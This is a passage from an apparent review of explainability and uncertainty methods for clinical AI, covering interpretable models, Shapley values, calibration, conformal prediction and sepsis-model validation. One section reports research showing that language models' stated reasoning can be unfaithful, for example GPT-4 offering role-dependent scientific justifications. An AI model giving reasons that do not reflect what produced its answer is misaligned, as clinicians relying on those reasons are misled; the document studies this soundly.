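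The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern about asthma. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But they decided against using the networks because there might be similar patterns they hadn't found, perhaps one for pregnant women, who might also have received unusually aggressive care. They chose logistic regression instead, because anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

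More testing on stored cases would not have exposed the model's error about asthma. The asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so predicting low risk would have been correct for most of them. A trial might have exposed the error, but only by sending people with asthma home. This is a serious difficulty for relying on accuracy alone.

London replies that the model was not biased, that it correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who gets the care. Rich Caruana largely agrees. In his 2022 slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he calls the original model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. Someone who thought hard about the data might have foreseen the problem with asthma, but they would also have had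 to think of every other affected group, whereas a readable model supplies a list to check.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 factors. Their model fits a curve for each factor's effect on risk and adds the curves together, along with ten terms for pairs of factors. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. The model learned the asthma rule too, but an expert could delete or redraw that term. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. The researchers suspected the same cause but could not confirm it from the curves, which show how the model uses a factor but not why the pattern is in the data.

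Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful factors, such as diagnoses and laboratory results. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the models, they found errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Rudin also argues that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program used by US courts that needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, roughly 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

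Rudin's case is weaker for images and genetic data, where Babic and colleagues expect a ban on opaque models to reduce accuracy. She answers that developers can build some interpretability into image models without reducing accuracy. Interpretability is also a matter of degree. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, and Rudin says that people can handle only about seven things at once, so a doctor could check each term but could hardly keep the whole calculation in mind.

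For risk scores built from health records, it seems fair to make developers show that an interpretable model does worse before they offer an opaque one. That would take little extra work, and it might prevent errors like the asthma rule. The same demand is harder to justify for scans, where the opaque model may find cancers that a simpler one would miss.

### How software computes an explanation

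Many developers keep the opaque model and add explanations. A common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% for patients with neither of two factors, 30% with factor A alone, 20% with factor B alone and 60% with both. For a patient with both, the software has to divide the 50 points between 10% and 60%. It adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

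| Order | Points from A | Points from B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20 | 30 |
| B first, then A | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

In the explanation, A therefore gets 30 points and B gets 20. The points always add up to the full difference, and they correctly show that A raised this patient's predicted risk more than B did.

These credits do not show how the factors work together. In the first model, A alone adds 20 points and B alone adds 10, which would bring the risk only to 40%. The other 20 points appear only when a patient has both factors, and the method splits them equally between A and B. A second model, with no such interaction, might predict 40% with A alone, 30% with B alone and 60% with both, and its factors would get the same credits. A doctor who asked what each model would predict without factor A would get 20% from the first and 30% from the second.

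The credits also don't identify causes. If a pneumonia model had learned the asthma rule, an asthma patient's explanation would probably show asthma lowering the risk. That might startle an alert doctor, which is an advantage of such explanations. But the explanation would leave out intensive care, and a less alert doctor might conclude that asthma is protective.

With 46 factors there are about 70 trillion combinations, so for larger models the software usually approximates the credits from a sample or with a mathematical shortcut. The model also needs a value for every factor, so the software must fill in a value for any factor it leaves out. One option is to substitute values from other patients, but the credits then depend on which patients it uses. *AI-driven diagnostic and prognostic models for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* lists disagreement between explanation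 tools and the lack of confidence intervals as open problems. Its example is a chart that highlights a patient's platelet count while the liver specialist is looking at trends in two liver enzymes.

### Whether added explanations mislead

Rudin argues that added explanations "must be wrong". If a simple explanation matched the model in every case, the hospital could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which those are. An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different factors. According to Rudin, ProPublica journalists approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, then wrongly concluded that COMPAS itself used race. It may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Exact Shapley values avoid part of this objection because they come from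 the model's own outputs, but they can still leave out what the doctor needs, as the two models with identical credits show.

Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works, and add that changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) reports a related worry from Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam about heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model. In their view, a map may highlight part of a lung without showing what about it mattered, and doctors then tend to assume that the model relied on whatever they would have looked for. To show how little a map can convey, Rudin uses a photograph of a dog for which the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the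 same.

Researchers tested seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays showing ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* (2022). Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that the maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating the disease. This is a good reason not to use the maps to find lesions, but it is weaker evidence that they misrepresent how the models work, because a model may have relied on the wrong part of the image. For example, an accurate map for the skin-lesion classifier that had learned to rely on rulers would highlight the ruler and so fail this kind of test.

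Holm defends added explanations by comparing them to the ideal gas law. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but it still helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. So even if added explanations "must be wrong," as Rudin argues, they could still be useful simplifications. But scientists know when the gas law fails, and nobody knows as much about when most explanation methods fail. Holm accepts that these methods must meet the same standard, but thinks it is too early to say they can't.

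According to Holm, critics of added explanations accept their use in developing models but object to using them to justify a single output. That distinction seems right for now. A developer who sees rulers highlighted in hundreds of images can remove the rulers and run the model again, while a clinician with one patient usually has no such check. Experiments can test whether explanations nevertheless help clinicians catch errors.

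### Whether patients are owed reasons

Some philosophers think that patients are owed reasons for a model's recommendation, however accurate the model is. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch imagine a breast cancer patient whose doctor uses a highly accurate model. The model ranks removal of both breasts as the treatment most likely to succeed and gives her preferred treatment a low chance of success. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each treatment but can't explain the ranking. Bjerring and Busch conclude that the patient cannot make an informed decision. Holm agrees that validation alone is not enough when doctor and patient are meant to decide together.

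One reply to London's comparison with drugs is that even if nobody knows how a drug works, a doctor can tell the patient who took part in the trials and how they fared. A model might instead rely on hundreds of variables, including coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy, in a combination that makes no sense to anyone.

But a hospital can also tell Mary who was in the model's tests and how accurate it was for women like her, if the maker discloses it. And her question is what would happen to her under each treatment. A list of the factors that influenced the ranking would not answer that, whereas trial results might. Durán and Jongsma argue that the threat to patients' autonomy comes from a lack of choice, not from opacity. In their view, software should offer several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects, and the doctor should be able to explain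 what each would mean for the patient. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, doubt that explanations as currently conceived can serve patients' interests at all. (This is Søren Holm, not the Sune Holm who defends explanations.)

Patients have a stronger claim to an explanation when a model rations care. Babic and colleagues, who otherwise oppose requiring explanations, would use an interpretable model to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines, even if it were less accurate, because fairness requires clear criteria set in advance. A patient refused dialysis can contest a published rule, but can do little with an after-the-fact approximation of one.

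Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretability on the more practical ground that accurate advice does no good if clinicians ignore it. They cite research showing that people often reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well, especially if they find the program opaque. Suppose an opaque model would bring a benefit equivalent to 20 correct alarms per 1,000 patients if clinicians always followed it, and an interpretable one would bring 17. If clinicians act on half of the first model's outputs and 70% of the second's, the benefits fall to 10 and 11.9, and the less accurate model does more good. London could accept this, since he also wants trials that measure patients' outcomes. The argument depends on how clinicians behave, and it fails if they follow an interpretable model's bad advice as readily as its good advice.

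### Language models' stated reasoning

Language models can give reasons for their answers in plain prose, but this doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because those reasons are a further output and something else may have produced the answer. Stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

In a test that Harvard Magazine described in 2025, GPT-4 recommended growth hormone treatment for a boy when it was given the role of his doctor, but gave scientific grounds for refusing the treatment when it was given the role of the insurer. The boy's condition was the same both times, so the role made the difference, and the science alone can't account for the refusal. A single case doesn't show how often this happens.

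*Augmentation or erosion?*, the October 2026 review, concludes that written rationales, like heat maps and Shapley values, often fail to let clinicians check a system's reasoning. A persuasive rationale may increase trust without making it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. The review cites work on safeguards for language models that favours tying answers to identified sources, showing uncertainty and setting clear rules for passing a case to a person. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* also warns that fluent explanations from conversational systems may be incorrect or produced after the fact. These are reviewers' judgments, not measured rates of unfaithful reasoning.

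Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by adding a misleading hint to the model's input, such as a note that a colleague suspects a blood clot in the lung. If the hint changes the diagnosis but the stated reasoning mentions only the patient's symptoms, the reasoning is unfaithful in that case. Even if a model passes, its stated reasoning may still omit other, untested influences.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish between explanations of how someone reached a judgment and justifications, which are reasons to think the judgment is a good one. If a language model advises against a drug and gives an interaction with another of the patient's drugs as the reason, a doctor can check the patient's chart and a drug reference, regardless of how the model arrived at its advice. The doctor has much less to check when the stated reason is a faint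 shadow that only the model can detect on a scan.

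## Methods for flagging a single output as unreliable

A doctor who cannot check the reasons for an output could still use a warning that the output is more likely than most to be wrong. Developers can compute such warnings from the model's probabilities, from disagreement among several models, or from how unusual the patient's data are. Each method depends on assumptions that may not hold in a given hospital, and some errors trigger no warning from any of them.

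### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, or ambiguity, remains however much one learns. The paper's example is a fair coin, which nobody can predict no matter how many tosses they have studied. Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, can be reduced by learning more. In the paper's second example, someone who speaks no Swahili is as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they would be about a coin toss, but a dictionary would settle it.

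Suppose that half of all patients with a certain set of recorded symptoms have had a heart attack and half have strained a muscle. A model that gives each diagnosis 50% is doing as well as it can with those data. More such records would not help, but a blood test for heart damage might. A model trained only on adults has a different problem with a six-year-old, because its training data include no similar cases. Training it on children would help, and until then a paediatrician is the better judge. *JUCAL* (2026) similarly distinguishes ambiguity, which measuring something new about each patient can reduce, from ignorance, which more training data reduces.

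Uncertainty does not always divide cleanly into aleatoric (inherent in the case) and epistemic (due to a lack of knowledge). Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, point out that a model can also be too simple for the pattern, like a straight line fitted to a risk that is high at both extremes of blood pressure. Data from more patients would not fix this but a better model would, so researchers disagree about which category it belongs to. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, describe how definitions of epistemic uncertainty can also conflict. If only two candidate models fit the data, and one gives a patient a 100% chance of being ill while the other gives her 0%, some definitions put epistemic uncertainty at its maximum because the models disagree completely,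 while others put it near zero because only two models are left. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two categories cannot cover all the meanings researchers have given them. A clinician probably only needs to ask whether the case could be settled by another test or by someone who has treated such patients before.

### Calibrated confidence

Most classifiers assign a probability to each possible diagnosis, and the highest is the model's confidence. The simplest warning sign is low confidence, provided the confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right.

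To measure how far a model falls short of this, researchers usually sort its answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size. The result is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. An invented model with 1,000 answers shows the calculation:

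| Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 3 points |
| 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0 points |

Its calibration error is 6 percentage points, or 0.06.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an older 5-layer image network with a newer 110-layer one. The newer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, further training can still improve its training score by raising its confidence. However, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites evidence that some recent designs are among the best calibrated.

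Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose the number that best fits a set of held-out cases, which have known answers and were not used in training. With two possible diagnoses, a raw score of 3 gives 95% confidence, and dividing it by 2 lowers that to 82%. The highest-scoring diagnosis stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The method assumes that new patients come from the same population as the held-out cases.

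A low calibration error does not guarantee useful warnings. In Lane's example, 60% of the cases in a dataset belong to one class. A model that gives every case a 60% probability of belonging to that class is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one case from another. Errors in different groups can also cancel out. If a model predicts a 30% risk for everyone, but the true risk is 20% for men and 40% for women, it looks well calibrated in a population that is half men and half women. A model that predicts a 0.1% risk for people whose true risk is 1% is off by less than one percentage point, even though the true risk is ten times the prediction. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found much larger calibration errors for patients with a condition than for those without it, no matter how the researchers grouped the answers.

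### Ensembles

A predicted probability doesn't show how much it would have changed with slightly different training data. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, measured this by training 1,000 simple models on random resamples of one heart-disease dataset. Two patients had similar estimated risks, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation of the 1,000 estimates was 7.6 percentage points for one and 15.3 for the other. They would flag the patient with the larger standard deviation and seek more information before any decision.

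Such a collection of models is called an ensemble. With neural networks, developers usually train several on the same data from different random starting points, which multiplies the computation required. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, tested two substitutes that need less computation, using software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. One, called dropout, runs a single network 30 times with different parts switched off at random. The other runs the network on six flipped or rotated versions of the photograph. Flipping or rotating a photograph doesn't change which parts of it show vessels, so an answer that changes is suspect.

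To separate disagreement from ambiguity, researchers use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes/no question it is 0 when the probability is 0% or 100%, and 1 when it is 50%:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

disagreement = H(average p) − average of H(p)

If ten models all give a patient a 50% risk, the entropy of their average prediction and the average of their individual entropies are both 1 bit. The disagreement is the difference between the two, so it is 0, which suggests an ambiguous case. If five models give 10% and five give 90%, the average prediction is still 50%, but each model's own entropy is only 0.47 bits. The disagreement is therefore 0.53 bits, which suggests a lack of knowledge about the case.

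In practice, estimates of ambiguity and ignorance often flag the same cases. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports better separation from a model built to learn ambiguity separately. Its ignorance estimates were higher for wrong answers than for right ones, while its ambiguity estimates were nearly the same for both. A model designed to separate the two may therefore be able to do so, but a hospital should not assume that an ordinary ensemble does.

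Ensembles help only if their members make different mistakes. Models trained on the same records can all learn the same false pattern and agree on a wrong output.

### Chow's rule

A rule that Chow published in 1970 turns confidence into a decision about when to refer a case to a person. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a referral cost d. If the model's top probability is p, its answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering costs 1 − p on average. Referring is cheaper when

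1 − p > d, or p < 1 − d

If a referral is a fifth as bad as an error, the model should refer every case in which its top probability is below 80%. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, observe that this rule doesn't need exact probabilities, since a top probability of 88% leads to the same decision as one of 96%. Because probabilities from flexible models can be unreliable, they train models to learn directly which side of the cutoff a case is on.

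The rule in this form treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. Suppose a missed illness counts as a loss of 1, a false alarm as a loss of 1/9 (the ratio behind a 10% threshold probability), and a referral as a loss of 0.05. For a patient whose risk is p, the expected loss is p if the model answers "healthy" and (1 − p)/9 if it answers "ill". Referral is the best choice when both exceed 0.05, that is, when the risk is between 5% and 55%. A patient with a 10% risk should therefore see a clinician, even though the model is 90% confident that the patient is healthy.

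Chow's rule gives the lowest average loss if the probabilities and the losses assigned to errors and referrals are correct, but both are hard to estimate. The loss from a referral includes the clinician's time and mistakes, and it rises when the queue is long.

### Selective prediction

Selective prediction lets a model answer only the cases in which its confidence is above a cutoff and refer the rest. It doesn't require anyone to quantify the burden of a referral, which is often impossible. The share of cases the model answers is its coverage. Raising the cutoff lowers coverage and, if confidence is a good guide to correctness, also lowers the error rate among the answered cases. A curve of error against coverage shows this trade-off across all cutoffs.

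Take the earlier example of a model that gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, with 80 of the errors among the 200 least confident cases. The table adds some further invented points on its curve, along with the best and worst cases for comparison:

| Coverage | Error if every wrong answer ranked last | Error of the example model | Error if confidence were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
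| 90% | 0% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 80% | 0% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 1.0% | 10% |

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set the trade-off between error and coverage, the share of cases the model decides itself. A hospital can fix the error rate it will tolerate and seek the highest coverage, or fix the coverage and seek the lowest error. It might fix the coverage if staff can review only 200 of every 1,000 cases.

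A model's error rate on a few hundred test cases may be low by luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method that accounts for this. The software sorts held-out cases by the model's confidence, tries a cutoff, and uses the number of errors above it to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. If the limit exceeds the target, the software tries a higher cutoff, and otherwise a lower one. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on photographs of everyday objects, using a network with an error rate of about 6.5% and a target of 1%. The network answered 79% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The method guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, that the true error rate on answered images would not exceed the target.

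Guaranteeing a low error rate takes a lot of data. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1% at a single cutoff chosen in advance, a hospital needs 299 answered cases without an error. For a rare disease, a model could meet this target by classifying every patient as healthy, so the hospital should also limit the error rate among ill patients.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the distance between a real curve and the perfect one to five causes:

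- cases that are ambiguous on the available data
- a model too limited to learn the pattern
- confidence that ranks cases in the wrong order
- too few test cases
- imperfect training, or a shift in the data

Recalibration does little about any of these problems. Temperature scaling adjusts all the confidence scores together and rarely changes their order, so the same cases still go to a person. Maganti likewise found that it did not improve referrals in the retinal images. Chow's rule needs correct probabilities, whereas a cutoff chosen on test cases needs only the correct order. A model can be well calibrated and still rank cases poorly, or the reverse. Rabanser and Papernot recommend methods that can reorder the cases, such as combining several models.

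### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes another approach. Instead of withholding an uncertain answer, it gives a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the usual algorithm. For a 10% error rate and 99 calibration cases, it works as follows:

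1. Set aside 99 patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use in training.
2. Give each patient a score: 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − error rate), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new patient, calculate the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were the true one, and keep every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

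If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For a breathless patient with probabilities of 55% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure, 10% for a clot in the lung and 5% for asthma, the set is pneumonia and heart failure. If the model gave pneumonia 92%, the set would contain only pneumonia. A large set is therefore a sign that the output may be unreliable, and so is an empty set, which occurs when no diagnosis reaches 15%.

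If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any place when all 100 scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. Ties can only raise this chance. Even a useless model meets the 90% target, but its sets are too large to help anyone.

"Coverage" here instead means how often the set contains the truth. The guaranteed coverage is an average over both patients and possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, a hospital's actual coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

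Averaging over patients is the more serious weakness. Suppose coverage is 95% in nine-tenths of patients and 45% in the rest:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 85.5% + 4.5% = 90%

The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients, so it can hold even if the prediction sets for a tenth of them are wrong more often than right. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example in which a doctor's predictions are never correct for patients under 25 but are correct often enough for older patients to keep the average at the guaranteed level. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to small sets, so a clinician who acts only when the set contains a single diagnosis may find that fewer than 90% of those diagnoses are right.

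Patients would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them, but Barber and colleagues explain why no method can give a useful one without further assumptions. When the data include continuous measurements, no calibration case exactly matches the new patient, so unless similar patients have similar outcomes, the calibration cases cannot rule out that this patient is an exception. A method that predicts a number, such as a fall in blood pressure, could meet such a guarantee only with ranges that are infinitely wide on average.

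Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee: 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of patients. One way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of its members. But this makes the ranges very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better.

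A hospital can get coverage guarantees for groups named in advance by running the algorithm separately for each. Angelopoulos and Bates describe doing this for ethnic groups and for true diagnoses, so that the same guarantee holds for people with and without cancer. Each group needs its own calibration cases. At a 10% error rate, a group with fewer than nine cases gets a prediction set containing every possible diagnosis, and the groups most at risk of being badly served are often the smallest.

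### Inputs unlike the training data

The guarantees in the last two sections fail if new patients differ from the calibration cases. Some software therefore checks each patient's data before using them. COMPOSER, for example, returns "indeterminate" when the data fail this check. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the simplest design as a separate filter that compares each new case with the training cases and passes it to the model only if it is similar enough. A hospital can add such a filter to any model, and staff can easily see why a case got no answer. But because the filter doesn't use the model's output, it cannot flag a case that resembles the training cases but gets an uncertain prediction.

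The filter might measure how far an input is from the nearest training cases, or estimate how common similar inputs were in training. It could catch a broken sensor, a mistyped value or, in an example from Kompa and colleagues, an MRI scan of someone whose organs are mirrored left to right.

Any such filter depends on how it measures similarity. A measure that gives every unit equal weight treats the difference between potassium levels of 4 and 7 the same as the difference between ages 40 and 43, although only the potassium difference puts a patient in danger. If the measure gives weight to irrelevant features, such as the hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, the filter flags patients whom the model could handle well.

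No filter can catch every unfamiliar condition, whatever measure it uses. To be useful, it must accept the data of most ordinary patients, so it will also accept an unfamiliar condition that produces data in the same range. For example, if a new virus caused pneumonia that looked the same on an X-ray as a familiar kind but needed a different drug, a filter that inspected only the X-ray could not detect the difference. Developers can train a detector on examples of a known danger, but they cannot collect examples of conditions that nobody has encountered.

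### Learning to defer

The methods described so far refer a case when the model is likely to be wrong, regardless of whether the clinician is likely to be right. Learning to defer estimates both probabilities. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about one scan, and a radiologist, who finds that kind difficult, has a 60% chance. On a second scan, the model has an 85% chance and the radiologist 98%. A rule that refers every case below 80% confidence sends the radiologist the first scan, and the pair get an average of 1.45 out of two scans right. Referring the second scan instead raises the average to 1.68.

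In learning to defer, developers train the model and the deferral rule together on cases with both a true diagnosis and a clinician's judgment. Such records are scarcer than ordinary training data. Maganti chose simpler rules for the retinal images partly because learning to defer assumes that the expert's accuracy is known. That accuracy may also change, so a rule fitted to experienced radiologists in the daytime could defer the wrong scans to a tired trainee at night.

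### Warnings for language models

A language model can word the same diagnosis in many ways, so the probability of one wording is a poor measure of confidence. The easiest alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. But the number it gives is also generated text, and developers can only tell whether it matches the true error rate by testing it on questions with known answers.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures agreement in meaning. Suppose a model gives ten answers about a breathless patient. Six of them amount to a clot in the lung, whether the words are "pulmonary embolism", "PE" or "a lung clot". Three mean pneumonia and one means heart failure. Software, often another language model, puts answers with the same meaning together, and the entropy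 of the groups is

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.3

Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten different diagnoses would score 3.3. If the software compared only wording, it could score ten phrasings of the same correct diagnosis as complete disagreement.

Agreement across different instructions can serve the same purpose. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, adapted a language model to children's epilepsy clinics in Uganda. Their software revised the model's instructions by comparing its suggestions with local doctors' prescriptions, and the researchers kept five versions. Under each version, the model proposes three drug regimens, which get weights of 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04 in order of preference. The software averages these weights across versions, giving more influence to versions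 that did better on other patients. If all five counted equally, a regimen that was first choice in three and second choice in two would have a confidence of 0.55. The most confident half of cases reached 95% precision, judged by what the treating doctors prescribed, so a mistake the model shared with the doctors would count as correct.

A second model can also check the first one's answer, but this helps less when the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the first model gives 100 wrong answers and the checker catches 80% of the errors it doesn't share. If the models share no errors, 20 wrong answers get through, but if they share 50, 60 get through, made up of the 50 shared errors and 10 of the others. A checker from the same developer, or one trained on much the same text, may share many errors with the first model. Giving the checker a trusted document to compare answers with, such as a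 guideline, should reduce the overlap.

An output is often unreliable because the question leaves out important information. A woman who asks whether she can take ibuprofen may not mention her kidney disease, and ten answers can agree while all overlooking it. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that a single uncertainty score is too limited for such conversations, and that the model should ask a follow-up question. Here, the woman's reply would resolve the ambiguity.

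### Errors that escape

Most of these warnings depend on low confidence, disagreement or unfamiliar data, so an error that comes with none of them is hard to catch. One example is the pneumonia model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. Its predictions matched the stored cases, so calibration tests and conformal prediction would not have revealed the error. An ensemble trained on the same records would probably have made the same error. The training data included many people with asthma, so a filter for unusual inputs would not have flagged them. A language model that had picked up a similar pattern from its training text could repeat it in every answer, and a checker trained on the same text could miss it.

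When the stored diagnoses are right, a test can show how common confident errors are. It might show that 3% of a model's most confident answers are wrong, but not which ones. Two patients with identical recorded data get the same output, and any fixed method gives both the same warning. If the output is right for one and wrong for the other, no calculation on those data can flag only the wrong one. Catching that error takes other information, such as a further test, a clinician's examination or an expert's finding that the model uses a bad rule.

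### Comparing the methods

Only selective prediction and conformal prediction can guarantee an error rate, and only when new patients resemble the held-out ones. It therefore makes sense to filter out unfamiliar inputs before using either method, even though the filter will miss some. However, each added warning also means referring some patients whom the model would have got right.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | When it fails |
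|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Held-out patients with known diagnoses | Nothing about one patient; good calibration makes confidence match accuracy on average | The patients change, or errors in different groups cancel out |
| Ensemble | Several models, or repeated runs of one | Nothing | All the models have learned the same mistake |
| Chow's rule | Correct probabilities, and the costs of errors and referrals | The lowest average cost | The probabilities or the costs are wrong |
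| Selective prediction with an error limit | Held-out patients with known diagnoses, often hundreds | An error rate below the target among answered cases, with a chosen probability | The patients change, or the errors fall mostly on one group |
| Conformal prediction | Held-out patients with known diagnoses, ideally about 1,000 | A set that contains the truth at the chosen rate, on average | The patients change, a small group gets poor coverage, or the sets are too large to use |
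| Filter for unfamiliar inputs | Training data and a measure of similarity | Nothing about unfamiliar patients | The new condition produces familiar data, or the measure ignores what matters |
| Learning to defer | Clinicians' judgments on cases with known diagnoses | Nothing, unless the estimates of both error rates are right | The staff or their workload changes |
| Agreement across repeated answers | Several answers to each question, grouped by meaning | Nothing | The model gives the same wrong answer every time |
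| Second model as checker | Another model, preferably with a trusted source | Nothing | Both models make the same mistake |

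## Accuracy measured on stored and simulated cases

The simplest way to measure a clinical model's accuracy is to run it on past cases with known answers. These may be health records, images or written descriptions of patients. Testers hide the diagnosis from the model and, if it predicts future events, everything staff recorded after the time of the prediction. A model usually does best on patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data, so a test by outsiders at other hospitals is stronger evidence than the developer's own figures.

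### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of health-record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals later used. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, which found an AUC of 0.63. The model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis, and about one flag in eight was correct. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model was only a little better than chance.

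*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 stays at four US health systems. The new version was already sending alerts there, while the old one ran without sending any. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. All four systems had first adjusted the new version to data from their own past patients, so the results do not show how well it works without that adjustment.

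For each site, the researchers chose the cutoff at which the new version caught 60% of septic patients:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff score (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic stays left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

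MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but flags were more often correct in Oregon, where sepsis was over three times as common. At these cutoffs, flagging patients in Oregon is better than flagging no one if the benefit of a true alarm is at least 2.8 times the harm of a false one. In Michigan, the benefit must be at least 6.7 times the harm. The same model could be accurate enough for one hospital and not for another. A hospital also can't borrow another's cutoff. Michigan, for example, would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's.

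The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour but had no blood count. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to 42%.

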